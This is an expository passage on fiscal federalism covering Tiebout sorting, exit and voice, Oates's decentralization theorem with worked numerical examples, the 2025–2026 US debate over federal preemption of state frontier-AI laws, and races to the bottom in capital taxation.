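If each kind of household were spread evenly among the towns, the average household would gain about $830 a year. Once the retired couples have moved to Dale, the workers to Elton and the families to Ford, the average gain is about $2,330. By choosing Ford over Elton, the families showed, without being asked, that Ford's services, including its good schools, were worth at least $5,000 a year more to them.

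People sort themselves among towns less completely if moving is expensive. A retired couple in Elton would gain only $500 a year by moving to Dale, so they may well stay and keep paying for a pool they never use. Tiebout acknowledged the cost of moving and compared it to the cost of a shopping trip.

### Objections to the model

In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (1981), the economist Truman Bewley proved that a rigorous version of Tiebout's theory leads to an efficient outcome, but only under special assumptions that make local public goods "essentially private". If twice as many residents always need twice as many teachers and police officers, for example, a town's services are like haircuts, and something like a market can provide them. When Bewley relaxed the assumptions, people might keep moving and never settle, or might settle in a wasteful arrangement.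 He concluded that Tiebout's idea did not lead to a satisfactory general theory.

The waste can arise when residents really do share a service. Suppose a library costs $2,000 a year however many people use it, and ten households would each pay up to $300 a year for one. If five live in each of two towns, a library would cost each household $400, so neither town builds one. If one household moves, the other town has six, and a library would still cost each of them $333. No household gains by moving alone, although all ten could have a library for $200 each if they lived in the same town.

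*The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (Stiglitz, 1982) found that competition among towns is efficient only under fairly restrictive assumptions. Real towns violate one of these assumptions by taxing property. A household can buy a small house in a rich town, pay little tax and use the same schools as everyone else, and the town becomes crowded if many households do this. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) found large efficiency losses from this in a model of a metropolitan area. Towns could avoid these losses by charging every household the same amount, but few voters would accept that.

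*The Market for Local Public Goods* (Banzhaf 2014) defends Tiebout against this criticism by arguing that zoning can prevent the crowding. If a town allows only large houses, nobody can move in without paying a large tax bill. This may be efficient, but it also shuts poor households, who have the most reason to leave a badly run city, out of the towns they might want to move to.

### Sorting and discovery

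Moving could sort people well among existing policies, or it could make governments find better ones. Tiebout's argument is almost entirely about sorting, since his towns keep their taxes and services fixed. The towns that suit enough people attract them as residents.

Suppose Ford could get the same results from its schools for $6,000 per household by using a teaching method no town has tried. Its families are paying $2,000 too much, but they will not leave, because no other town offers anything better. If Elton tried the method and matched Ford's schools, families would start to move there, and Ford would have to respond. So departures can spread a discovery, but some government has to make it first, and governments have reason to wait for others to do so.

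Tiebout assumed that towns kept their costs down, partly because they competed with one another. *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, questions how much pressure departures can apply, since people who leave cannot take their land with them. Suppose a town starts wasting $2,000 per household every year. If buyers expect a 5% return on their money, the price of a house there will fall by about $40,000. The cheaper housing then makes up for the waste, so people stop leaving and the waste can go on. Homeowners who were there at the start bear the loss and cannot escape it by selling. They do have a good reason to vote against the mayor, so the remaining pressure on the town comes from voters rather than from departures.

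### Whether people move for better services

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested whether people move when a place gets better or worse. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles half a mile across and followed each one from 1990 to 2000, as factories that had to report releases of toxic chemicals opened and closed. They used difference-in-differences to compare circles near a factory with similar circles elsewhere.

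| Pollution in the neighbourhood | Effect on population, counting every neighbourhood equally | Effect on population, giving more weight to populous neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Present in 1990 | 10–16% lower | 3–5% lower |
| Arrived during the 1990s | 5–9% lower | No clear effect |
| Ended during the 1990s | 5–7% higher | About 3% higher |

People seem to respond to their surroundings, although the much smaller estimates in the last column suggest that the large percentages come mostly from places where few people live. Earlier studies of toxic waste sites, which used larger areas, had found little movement. But the circles Banzhaf and Walsh used are not jurisdictions. Their most careful comparisons were only between neighbourhoods within the same school district or postcode, so someone who moved away from a factory might still have had the same mayor and school board. This is good evidence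 that people care about where they live, but it doesn't show much about whether governments lose residents by governing badly.

Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, looked at a much longer period, using American data going back to 1850. They argued that if people choose towns mainly for their taxes and services, cheaper travel and communication should have sorted people more thoroughly and made towns less alike. They found the opposite. The variation in school taxes among a sample of towns fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992, and counties became more alike in how they voted for president and how much they spent on schools.

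Rhode and Strumpf also cite a national housing survey in which only 5% of households that had recently moved gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. About half had moved mainly for work, or for family and friends. They conclude that people do sort as Tiebout described, but that other forces have long overwhelmed this sorting.

State governments also gave more and more money to poor school districts over this period, which would have made spending more equal even if people were sorting themselves as Tiebout predicted. But this aid cannot explain why the populations of different places became more alike. In the simulations in *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (Bayer and McMillan 2012), cheaper commuting led to much more segregation by race and education, which seems to contradict Rhode and Strumpf. The two findings may be consistent, however, because Rhode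 and Strumpf found that most segregation today is between neighbourhoods of the same town. Those neighbourhoods get roughly the same services, so people must be choosing between them for other reasons, such as who lives there.

### Whether competition improves schools

The best-known test of the discovery claim concerns American school districts. Some metropolitan areas have one large district, while others have dozens, so parents there can change schools by moving a few miles. Simply comparing test scores could mislead, because school quality may itself affect the number of districts. For example, small districts may choose to merge with a neighbour that is doing well. In *Does Competition among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?*, Hoxby (2000) therefore used streams to isolate differences in the number of districts that were unrelated to current school quality. Streams were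 hard to cross when officials first drew the boundaries, so areas with many streams tended to end up with more districts. She found that areas with more choice had higher test scores and lower spending. Little of the effect came from sorting, which suggested that the schools themselves had improved.

The economist Jesse Rothstein then tried to reproduce the result. *Does Competition Among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?* (Rothstein 2005) reported several errors in Hoxby's data and programs. Some Ohio school districts had been assigned to Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina. One programming mistake matched some students to schools at random, so the results changed each time the program ran. When Rothstein ran it 10,000 times, the estimated effect of choice on reading scores ranged from 2.2 to 8.2 points.

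More seriously, the finding depended on Hoxby's own count of the larger streams, which she made by hand from printed maps. When Rothstein replaced it with counts that anyone could repeat, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. His preferred estimates were close to zero. Hoxby defended her results in a published reply, but Rothstein's criticism is persuasive, because a real effect of competition should not depend on one person's count of the streams.

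Vouchers, which pay for private schooling, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, let families change schools without moving house. This makes leaving far easier than it is in Tiebout's model, so such competition may work better. Hoxby (2003) reviewed American experiments with both in *School choice and school competition* and found that ordinary public schools improved when they faced this competition.

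### Fewer movers, and closed borders

The share of Americans who change homes each year fell from about 20% in the late 1940s to under 9% in the early 2020s, according to the Census Bureau. Greg Kaplan and Sam Schulhofer-Wohl, in *Understanding the Long-Run Decline in Interstate Migration* (2017), found that the share moving to another state each year fell by about half between 1991 and 2011. They think this happened largely because jobs in different states pay more similarly than they used to, and because people can now find out what a place is like without living there. If they are right, people move less because they have less to gain from it, not because they are trapped.

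Kaplan and Schulhofer-Wohl also report that about ten times as many people move between states as are needed to account for the changes in state populations. So for every 100 people who leave a state, about 90 arrive. A governor who wants to learn from departures has to detect a small difference between two large flows, most of which have nothing to do with the governor's policies.

Vanberg and Kerber thought a few people about to leave could be enough to discipline a government. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, based on a survey of more than 500 households, offers some support. It argues that a minority of well-informed movers may put enough pressure on towns to make up for everyone else being poorly informed.

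The law is the main obstacle to moving between countries. The United Nations estimated that 304 million people, or 3.7% of the world's population, lived outside their country of birth in 2024. In Gallup's worldwide surveys, about 16% of adults say they would like to move to another country permanently, far more than other countries admit. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep its people in, after more than two and a half million had left. Cuba required its citizens to get an exit permit until 2013.

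### When leaving weakens complaint

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how competition failed to improve a bad service in Nigeria. The state railway carried groundnuts hundreds of miles from the north of the country to the ports, and it kept carrying them badly even as trucks took away its business. Hirschman argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would otherwise have protested, had switched to trucks, while the government covered the railway's losses, so its managers did not suffer when those customers left.

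Albert Hirschman argued that when a public school declines, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools. Suppose 50 of a school's 500 families regularly attend meetings and press for changes. If 25 of those 50 leave, the school loses only 5% of its families but half its critics. Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He thought an organization recovers best if some customers leave quickly, as a warning, while others stay long enough to give it the time and money to improve.

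Some rulers have weakened voice by letting critics leave or forcing them out. East Germany expelled critics or let West Germany pay for their release, and elsewhere scholars and dissenters have found refuge with a rival ruler. But exit does not always weaken voice. In the autumn of 1989, thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, and many who stayed began to march. In a 1993 essay on the collapse of East Germany, Hirschman revised his view and argued that leaving and protesting had strengthened each other.

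In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (2019), Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz studied a much larger emigration, that of Swedes to the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. To separate the effects of emigration from those of local poverty, they used severe frosts in the 1860s, which had prompted people to leave places with easy access to a port. Towns that lost more people later had larger labour organizations, more strikes and higher voter turnout, and spent more on welfare. Workers who could credibly threaten to leave may have been harder for employers and officials to ignore. Exit seems to weaken voice when only the most active people leave and nobody in charge suffers for it, as on the Nigerian railway, whereas Swedish landowners suffered when they lost farmhands.

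### Comparing without moving

Voters can also put pressure on a government without leaving, by comparing it with its neighbours. Economists call this yardstick competition. Tiebout came close to the idea in a footnote, where he wrote that a city manager whose town has high costs compared with similar towns "will find himself out of a job", because every town's costs are on public record.

Comparison helps because voters often cannot tell whether bad news is their government's fault. Suppose that half of all governors are wasteful and always raise taxes. The other half are careful and raise taxes only when costs go up, which happens half the time and affects neighbouring states equally. If a governor raises taxes and voters know nothing else, the chance that the governor is wasteful is about 67%. If the neighbouring state has not raised its taxes, costs cannot have gone up, so the governor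 must be wasteful. If the neighbour has raised taxes too, the chance falls to 60%. Comparison can therefore mislead voters when neighbouring governors are both wasteful, because each makes the other look better.

Timothy Besley and Anne Case tested this with American data from 1960 to 1988 in *Incumbent Behavior* (1995). Governors who raised taxes were less likely to be re-elected, but voters punished them less if neighbouring states had raised taxes too. Governors who could run again tended to follow their neighbours' tax changes, while those barred by term limits did not. This contrast is the strongest part of the evidence, because if states had been following one another only to keep businesses from leaving, or because the same recession had hit them all, it should not have mattered whether the governor could run again.

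Later studies of local governments have been less encouraging. Teemu Lyytikäinen, in *Tax Competition among Local Governments* (2012), used a Finnish reform that forced some municipalities to raise their property taxes, and found no sign that their neighbours responded. The usual statistical methods would have indicated a response in the same data, so some earlier findings may also have been mistaken.

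Comparison can also embarrass countries. The results of the first international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, published in 2001, showed Germany below the average of the rich countries taking part, though Germans had thought their schools were among the best. The German states soon agreed on common standards, and the federal government paid to extend the school day. The comparison prompted these reforms but could not show which would work. Scores rose for about a decade and then fell, reaching their lowest level so far in 2022.

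People may also see a better-run neighbour and do nothing. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not get the signal. Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) and found that those who could watch were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. They seem to have watched West German television mostly for entertainment.

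### With nowhere to go and nothing to compare

Some of these pressures do not need rival national governments. Tiebout's towns and the neighbourhoods in California are already under a national government. If one government ruled the world and let towns set their own taxes, people could still move to the towns they preferred. Voters could also compare one province's schools with another's, provided the world government let provinces differ and published honest results. Moving and comparing would put pressure on local officials but not on the world government, because people would have no other country to move to or compare it with.

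Under a single world government, voters could still compare the present with the past if there were elections, but they do this poorly even now. In *Does the World Economy Swing National Elections?* (2009), Andrew Leigh studied 268 national elections held between 1978 and 1999 and separated growth that a country shared with the rest of the world from growth above or below that level. Voters rewarded leaders for both, but more for the shared growth, which was luck. Voters in richer countries, and in those where more people read newspapers, were better at telling the difference. Under a world government, voters could not learn to do so, because there would be no other countries to compare with.

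Protest would also survive if one government ruled everywhere, and protest has brought down governments. But the East Germans who marched in 1989 knew about West Germany and knew they could reach it through Hungary. Protesters under a single government would have no other country to compare theirs with or move to.

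## The decentralization theorem: local preferences against spillovers

Local government may be worth having even if nobody moves or compares one place with another, because people in different places want different things. A policy made locally can suit them better than one policy for the whole country. The economist Wallace Oates turned this idea into a theorem in his book *Fiscal Federalism* (1972).

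### What Oates proved

Oates considered a public good, such as policing, that several jurisdictions need. Each local government might provide the amount that is efficient for its own residents, meaning that no resident could gain from a different amount without another losing. Or the central government might provide the same amount everywhere. Oates's decentralization theorem holds that local provision is always at least as efficient as any uniform amount, provided that:

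- the good benefits only the residents of the jurisdiction where it is provided, so there are no spillovers;
- any given amount in a jurisdiction costs the central government as much as it costs the local one.

The proof is that a town will choose the uniform amount if that amount is best for its residents. Otherwise, it will choose an amount that suits them better, at the same cost and with no effect on anyone else.

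The theorem assumes that local governments choose well and, as Koethenbuerger (2007) notes in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, that the central government does not respond to differences in what people want. Oates later gave two reasons to expect the central government to behave this way. Local officials know local tastes and conditions better, and political pressure makes it hard for a national government to give some places more than others.

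The theorem assumes that local governments already know what their residents want and what the police can achieve, so it doesn't help in deciding which of two policing methods prevents more burglaries. Under Oates's conditions, two towns with identical tastes gain nothing from having separate governments. But their similarity would make them a good pair for testing the two methods.

### Two regions and one public good

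An invented example shows how spillovers change the result. Garth values each unit of a public good at 13, and Holm values it at 7. A share *s* of the benefit of each region's provision goes to the other region. If region *i* provides *g*ᵢ units and its neighbour provides *g*ⱼ, region *i* gains

*v*ᵢ × ((1 − *s*)*g*ᵢ + *s* *g*ⱼ) − *g*ᵢ²/2

where *v*ᵢ is 13 or 7 and the last term is the cost, which rises faster the more a region provides.

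A region choosing for itself adds units until the next one would cost more than it is worth to its own residents, which happens at *g*ᵢ = (1 − *s*)*v*ᵢ. Without spillovers, Garth provides 13 units and Holm 7. Garth gains 13 × 13 − 13²/2 = 84.5 and Holm gains 24.5, a total of 109. If a central government provides *g* units in both places, the total gain is 20*g* − *g*², which reaches its maximum of 100 at 10 units. Spillovers do not change this total, because each region receives as much from its neighbour as it gives away.

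If a fifth of the benefit spills over, Garth provides only 10.4 units and Holm 5.6, because neither counts what its neighbour gains. Garth gains 68.6 and Holm 30.2, a total of 98.9, so uniform provision is now slightly better. A central government that knew both regions' values and could treat them differently would count everyone's benefit and set *g*ᵢ = (1 − *s*)*v*ᵢ + *s* *v*ⱼ. That gives 11.8 units for Garth and 8.2 for Holm, for a total gain of 103.2.

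| Share of benefit that spills over | Separate choice | Uniform central provision | Informed centre, free to differentiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 100 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 104.7 | 100 | 105.8 |
| 0.2 | 98.9 | 100 | 103.2 |
| 0.4 | 82.9 | 100 | 100.4 |

Separate choice beats uniform provision until the spillover reaches about 18%, but it never beats a central government that knows each region's preferences and can provide different amounts. The case for local choice here therefore depends on the central government either having to provide the same amount everywhere or not knowing what each region wants. Not knowing can also lead it to choose uniform provision. If it knew that one region valued the good at 13 and the other at 7, but not which, it could provide 13 units to one and 7 to the other at random. With no spillovers, the total would be 109 if it guessed right and 73 if it guessed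 wrong, for an average of 91, so it would do better to provide 10 units to each.

Even if AI could give a central government that local knowledge, the government might not use it well.

### When politicians run the centre

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, dropped the assumption of uniformity. In their model, the central government pays for local public goods out of general taxation and can give each district a different amount. If governments wanted everyone to be as well off as possible, the usual drawbacks of centralization would disappear, as they do in the last column of the table. So they looked for the drawbacks in politics. When all districts share the cost of a project in one of them, representatives have reason to ask for too much spending in their own district and too little in others.

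Suppose that Garth's representatives control the national legislature and each region pays half of the total cost. With no spillovers, Garth gives itself 26 units and Holm none. Garth's benefit of 338 equals the total cost, so the country's net benefit is zero, compared with 109 under separate choice. It is also zero if Holm is in control. The net benefit rises as spillovers grow, because the region in control then wants some provision in the other region. It is 58.2 at a spillover of 0.2 and 87.4 at 0.4, more than the 82.9 from separate choice at that spillover.

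This resembles Oates's conclusion that local choice is better when spillovers are small and central provision is better when they are large, but it does not depend on uniformity and would hold even if both regions valued the good at 10. Besley and Coate also considered a more cooperative legislature, whose members try to maximize their joint benefit. Because other districts will pay part of the bill, voters then have reason to elect representatives who want more public spending than the voters do, and the country spends too much.

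In *Distributive Politics and the Costs of Centralization* (2002), Ben Lockwood modeled delegates from many regions voting on sets of local projects. He found that their choices responded too little to how much each region would benefit from its project. Suppose three regions want projects that cost 3, 4 and 5 and are worth 4, 5 and 20 to those regions. If all three share the costs equally, the first two delegates will vote for each other's projects and leave out the third, because adding it would only raise their regions' taxes. The most valuable project is not built, although the third region would have paid for it alone.

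Later work has complicated this trade-off. Koethenbuerger found that larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for centralization. Where local governments spend more than a central government would, larger spillovers also let residents benefit more from their neighbours' spending. Bloch and Zenginobuz (2015), in *Oates' Decentralization theorem with Imperfect Household Mobility*, found that letting people move favours centralization, because local governments that compete for residents provide fewer public goods, and because people under a central government can move to the region whose majority gets its way.

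### How large a country should be

Oates took the borders between jurisdictions as given. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore asked where those borders should be. In their model, the world's people are spread evenly along a line, and those who live close together want similar policies. Each country has one government in the middle of its territory, which costs the same however many people it serves. A larger country divides that cost among more taxpayers, but its people live further from the government on average, so its policies suit them less well.

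For example, suppose that each government costs 1 per person in the world, and that living a whole line's length from one's government would cost a person 100. With *N* equal countries, the average person lives 1/(4*N*) of the line from the government, so the total cost per person is 25/*N* + *N*. This is lowest with five countries, at 10, compared with 26 under a single world government.

Alesina and Spolaore found that majority voting creates more countries than is efficient, about seven in this example, because a majority can approve a new border regardless of how much everyone else loses. They also argued that free trade makes small countries more practical, since they can sell abroad what their own people will not buy. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, though the end of the European empires accounts for much of that increase.

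The single government does so badly in this model because it must set one policy for everybody, as in Oates's theorem. A real government could let policy vary between its territories.

### How far preferences differ

Without spillovers, Garth and Holm gain 9 from choosing separately, the square of half the gap between their valuations of 13 and 7. If they valued the good at 11 and 9, they would gain only 1. The gain also requires that people live near others who want the same things, as *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) points out. If half the people in each region valued the good at 13 and half at 7, both regions would average 10, so their governments would provide the same amount.

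In surveys, preferences and attitudes vary much more within countries than between them. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Armin Falk and colleagues measured traits such as patience, trust and willingness to take risks among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only about 8% to 14% of the variation. Careless or mistaken answers exaggerate the variation within countries, but probably not by enough to reverse the result. Alesina, Guido Tabellini and Francesco Trebbi found much the same in western Europe in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?* (2017). National attitudes had not converged since 1980, but the differences between countries were small compared with those within them.

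American states differ too, but none is uniform. Donald Trump won about 72% of the vote in Wyoming and 32% in Vermont in the 2024 presidential election, so more than a quarter of Wyoming's voters and nearly a third of Vermont's backed a candidate who lost their state. Choosing state by state would still give more people what they voted for than a single national result. Small differences in average opinion can also matter a great deal when they turn a minority into a majority.

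Even where residents agree, their government may not do what they want. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public opinion in each American state on 39 policies, in areas such as abortion, health care and education. States where more people supported a policy were more likely to have it, but state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Oates's theorem assumes that local governments are much more able, or willing, to do what residents want. A central government might do no better, but the gain from local choice in practice must be well below what the theorem implies.

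### State AI laws and federal preemption

The United States is now arguing over how to regulate frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and Oates's conditions hardly hold for them. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are closely related laws. Federal politicians have been trying to override all three through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law.

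In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order left Congress to write the national standard. A draft bill in June 2026 would have preempted state rules for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

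In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo annual audits and report serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as an incident that killed or seriously injured at least 50 people. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

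Supporters of preemption rely heavily on the argument from spillovers. In the plan it sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). A model trained in California may be in use in Ohio the same day, and an accident with it could do harm anywhere. Oates's reasoning implies that each state acting alone will take too little care, since most of the benefit of its precautions goes to outsiders. Some opponents of broad preemption accept part of this argument. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

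Supporters also argue that fifty sets of rules cost more to obey than one. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said on the same panel that the burden would fall hardest on small businesses. He cited state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is tax revenue from an assumed faster spread of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. States passed many general AI laws in 2025, and the small-business argument is stronger against these than against frontier laws, which target the few companies that can train the largest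 models.

Large spillovers justify a central rule only if the rule is good enough. In the example of Garth and Holm, a uniform level of 10 units is worth 100, but a uniform level of 5 is worth only 75, which is less than separate choice is worth even when 40% of the benefit spills over. The lawyer Charlie Bullock made a similar judgment about the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Fiefia objected that a ban on state rules would stop states from responding to new risks, and that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

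One solution is a federal minimum that states may exceed, which Trahan proposed in November 2026 as "floor preemption". In the example, suppose the spillover is 0.2 and the central government requires at least 8.2 units. Holm raises its provision from 5.6 to 8.2, and Garth stays at 10.4. The total is then 102.3, which is better than under either uniform provision or separate choice and close to what an informed central government achieves.

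But the example counts only benefits that cross state borders. Companies that sell one model nationwide may have to build it to the strictest state's rules, so Californian voters would in effect impose costs on people in Ohio. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, naming California and New York as the states most likely to impose such costs on others. A federal floor would not prevent this, because states could still set stricter rules. The choice between a floor and a single standard therefore depends largely on whether the harm that stricter state rules prevent in other states outweighs the costs they impose there, and nobody has measured this.

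Fiefia also defended state AI laws as "laboratories of democracy". States make poor laboratories for frontier safety. If California's law makes a company test a model more carefully, people in every state use that model, so researchers have no unaffected state for comparison. They could still learn something about administration, because California gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident and New York gives them 72 hours, and officials could see which deadline produces more useful reports. Laws about how people use AI, such as rules on children's chatbots or faked videos, are easier to compare because their effects stay mostly within the state.

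States do not always wait for a law's results either. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems with a weaker one, weeks before the original was due to take effect, so nobody will know how it would have worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued to block it.

The bipartisan National Governors Association proposed its own division of powers in *Governors Call for AI Action* (22 November 2026). The federal government would handle national and international risks from developing AI, and states would govern its use within their own responsibilities (Stanciuc, *‘Humans must stay in control’*, 2026). This roughly matches Oates's distinction, in which the central government handles spillovers and the states handle matters of local preference.

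At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Democrats had won both houses in the November elections, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Obernolte said in late November that Congress could still pass a bill that year. Fiefia doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within twelve months.

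California was meanwhile preparing to go further. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI systems, limiting the use of AI to design new AI, and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours, according to CalMatters in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December.

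## Races to the bottom

A state that writes stricter rules than its neighbours, as California plans to do for AI, risks losing business to them. In a race to the bottom, governments each lower a standard or a tax to attract business until all of them are worse off than if none had. Every government may recognise the mistake and its cause and still be unable to correct it alone.

### Two states that tax capital

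Suppose two states share 100 units of capital, such as factories and offices, and each charges a tax of *t* on every unit within its borders. State *i* holds

50 − *r*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)

units, where *t*ⱼ is the other state's tax and *r* measures how readily capital moves. If *r* is 2, a state that charges 1 more than its neighbour loses 2 units to it.

Suppose two states each have 50 units of capital when their taxes are equal, and *r* units move to the lower-tax state for each point of difference. A state that raises its tax slightly collects more on the capital that stays but loses the whole tax on the capital that leaves. Its revenue is highest when these effects balance, at *t*ᵢ = (50 + *r**t*ⱼ)/(2*r*), where *t*ⱼ is the other state's tax. If *r* is 2 and both states charge 40, each collects 2,000. If one then cuts its tax to 32.5, it attracts 15 units and collects 2,112.5, while the other's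 revenue falls to 1,400. The other's best reply is 28.75, the first then cuts to about 26.9, and they continue toward 25, where neither would gain by changing its tax alone. In general, both taxes settle at 50/*r*.

| How readily capital moves (*r*) | Tax where the race ends | Revenue of each state | Revenue if both kept to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 500 | 2,000 |

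Each state ends with the 50 units of capital it started with, but less tax revenue. The states stop cutting before their tax rates reach zero because each cut also reduces revenue from the capital they already have. The example exaggerates the gain from a tax agreement because it fixes the total amount of capital. In reality, high taxes in both states might lead investors to move to a third state or invest less.

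### Whether lower taxes are a loss

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan replied, in effect, that the states in this example deserve to lose. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), they treated government as a monopolist that raises as much money as it can, whatever its citizens want. On that assumption, competition between jurisdictions protects taxpayers much as a constitutional limit on taxes would.

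Suppose residents own the capital, and it becomes more mobile, so that *r* rises from 2 to 5. Each state collects 750 less. If officials would have spent that 750 on services worth only 450 to residents, the residents gain 300. If the services would have been worth 1,000, they lose 250. The tax rates are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a fall in rates whether a race has done harm.

Officials also decide what to cut, and they may close a library before they give up a wasteful contract. In *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), Wallace Oates looked for the predicted restraint and found no strong sign that more decentralized governments were smaller. Wilson concluded in a later survey, *Theories of Tax Competition*, that one cannot say in advance whether mobile capital makes self-interested governments behave better or worse.

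### When theory predicts a race

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski set out the standard case for a race in 1986. In their model, many small regions compete for mobile capital, the residents cannot move, and each region pays for its public services only by taxing capital. Wilson shows that such a region will spend until

*MB* = *MC*/(1 − *τε*)

where *MB* is the benefit of a little more public service, *MC* is its cost, *τ* is the tax as a share of the total cost of using capital, and *ε* is the percentage of capital that leaves when that cost rises by 1%. If the tax is a quarter of the cost and *ε* is 0.8, *MB* is 1.25 times *MC*. The region stops improving its schools while another $100 would still buy $125 worth of benefit, because it also counts the tax it would lose when capital left. But that capital goes to other regions, which tax it, so the country as a whole loses nothing. Every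 region therefore spends too little.

Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, reached the opposite result by changing what governments can do. In their model, each town's residents are alike and vote by majority on a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. The towns tax capital only enough to cover the cost of its police and fire protection, and they tighten the pollution limit until cleaner air is worth no more to residents than the wages they would give up for it. When a small town loosens its limit and attracts a little capital, the place that capital left loses only the tax revenue it was spending on that capital. One town's choice therefore doesn't harm the others, and the outcome is the best available for everyone.

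The law professor Richard Revesz built a wider argument on this in 1992 and restated it in reply to four critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997). He argued that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate there, and that people usually think competition between sellers is good. He accepted that this competition can fail. For example, a company with enough market power may obtain lax standards, which calls for a federal minimum, but a state with market power may impose standards that are too strict, which calls for a federal maximum. He concluded that the possibility of failure cannot justify the minimum standards on which American environmental law relies.

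Daniel Esty objected that states commonly tax capital at more than the cost of serving it. In Oates and Schwab's model, such taxes lead to lax standards because the state profits from attracting polluting factories. Revesz answered that the evidence on these taxes was mixed. Esty had also suggested that states overpay to win factories, probably meaning through tax breaks. In the model, subsidizing capital has the opposite effect and leads to standards that are too strict.

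Revesz was right that theory alone cannot show whether states will race to the top or the bottom. He was less convincing in arguing that federal environmental rules would not help much even if there were a race to the bottom, because states would then compete by lowering other standards or taxes. They may do so, but competing through tax breaks can still be less harmful than competing by allowing more air pollution.

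### Corporate tax rates

The average tax rate on company profits across the world's countries fell from about 40% in 1980 to between 23% and 24% in the early 2020s, much as the two-state example predicts. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008). When other countries cut their rates by one percentage point on average, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this response only among countries that let capital move freely.

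Much of what moves to low-tax countries is profit on paper. A drug company can assign its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay it royalties, without moving any laboratories. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinational companies shifted about 36% of the profits they earned outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

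Corporate tax revenue in OECD countries rose from a little over 2% of national income in 1980 to more than 3% in the early 2020s, even though tax rates fell. Governments had removed many deductions as they cut rates, and profits had grown as a share of the economy. This suggests that governments did compete to cut rates but lost less revenue than the fall in rates implies. They might have collected still more without this competition, though nobody can observe how much.

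### Environmental enforcement

Federal law limits water pollution, and American states cannot set looser limits to attract factories. But the states do most of the enforcement. Konisky (2007) reports in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* that they carried out 96% of Clean Water Act inspections in 2003. Nearly half of the senior state environmental officials he surveyed thought that enforcement mattered to companies choosing where to build.

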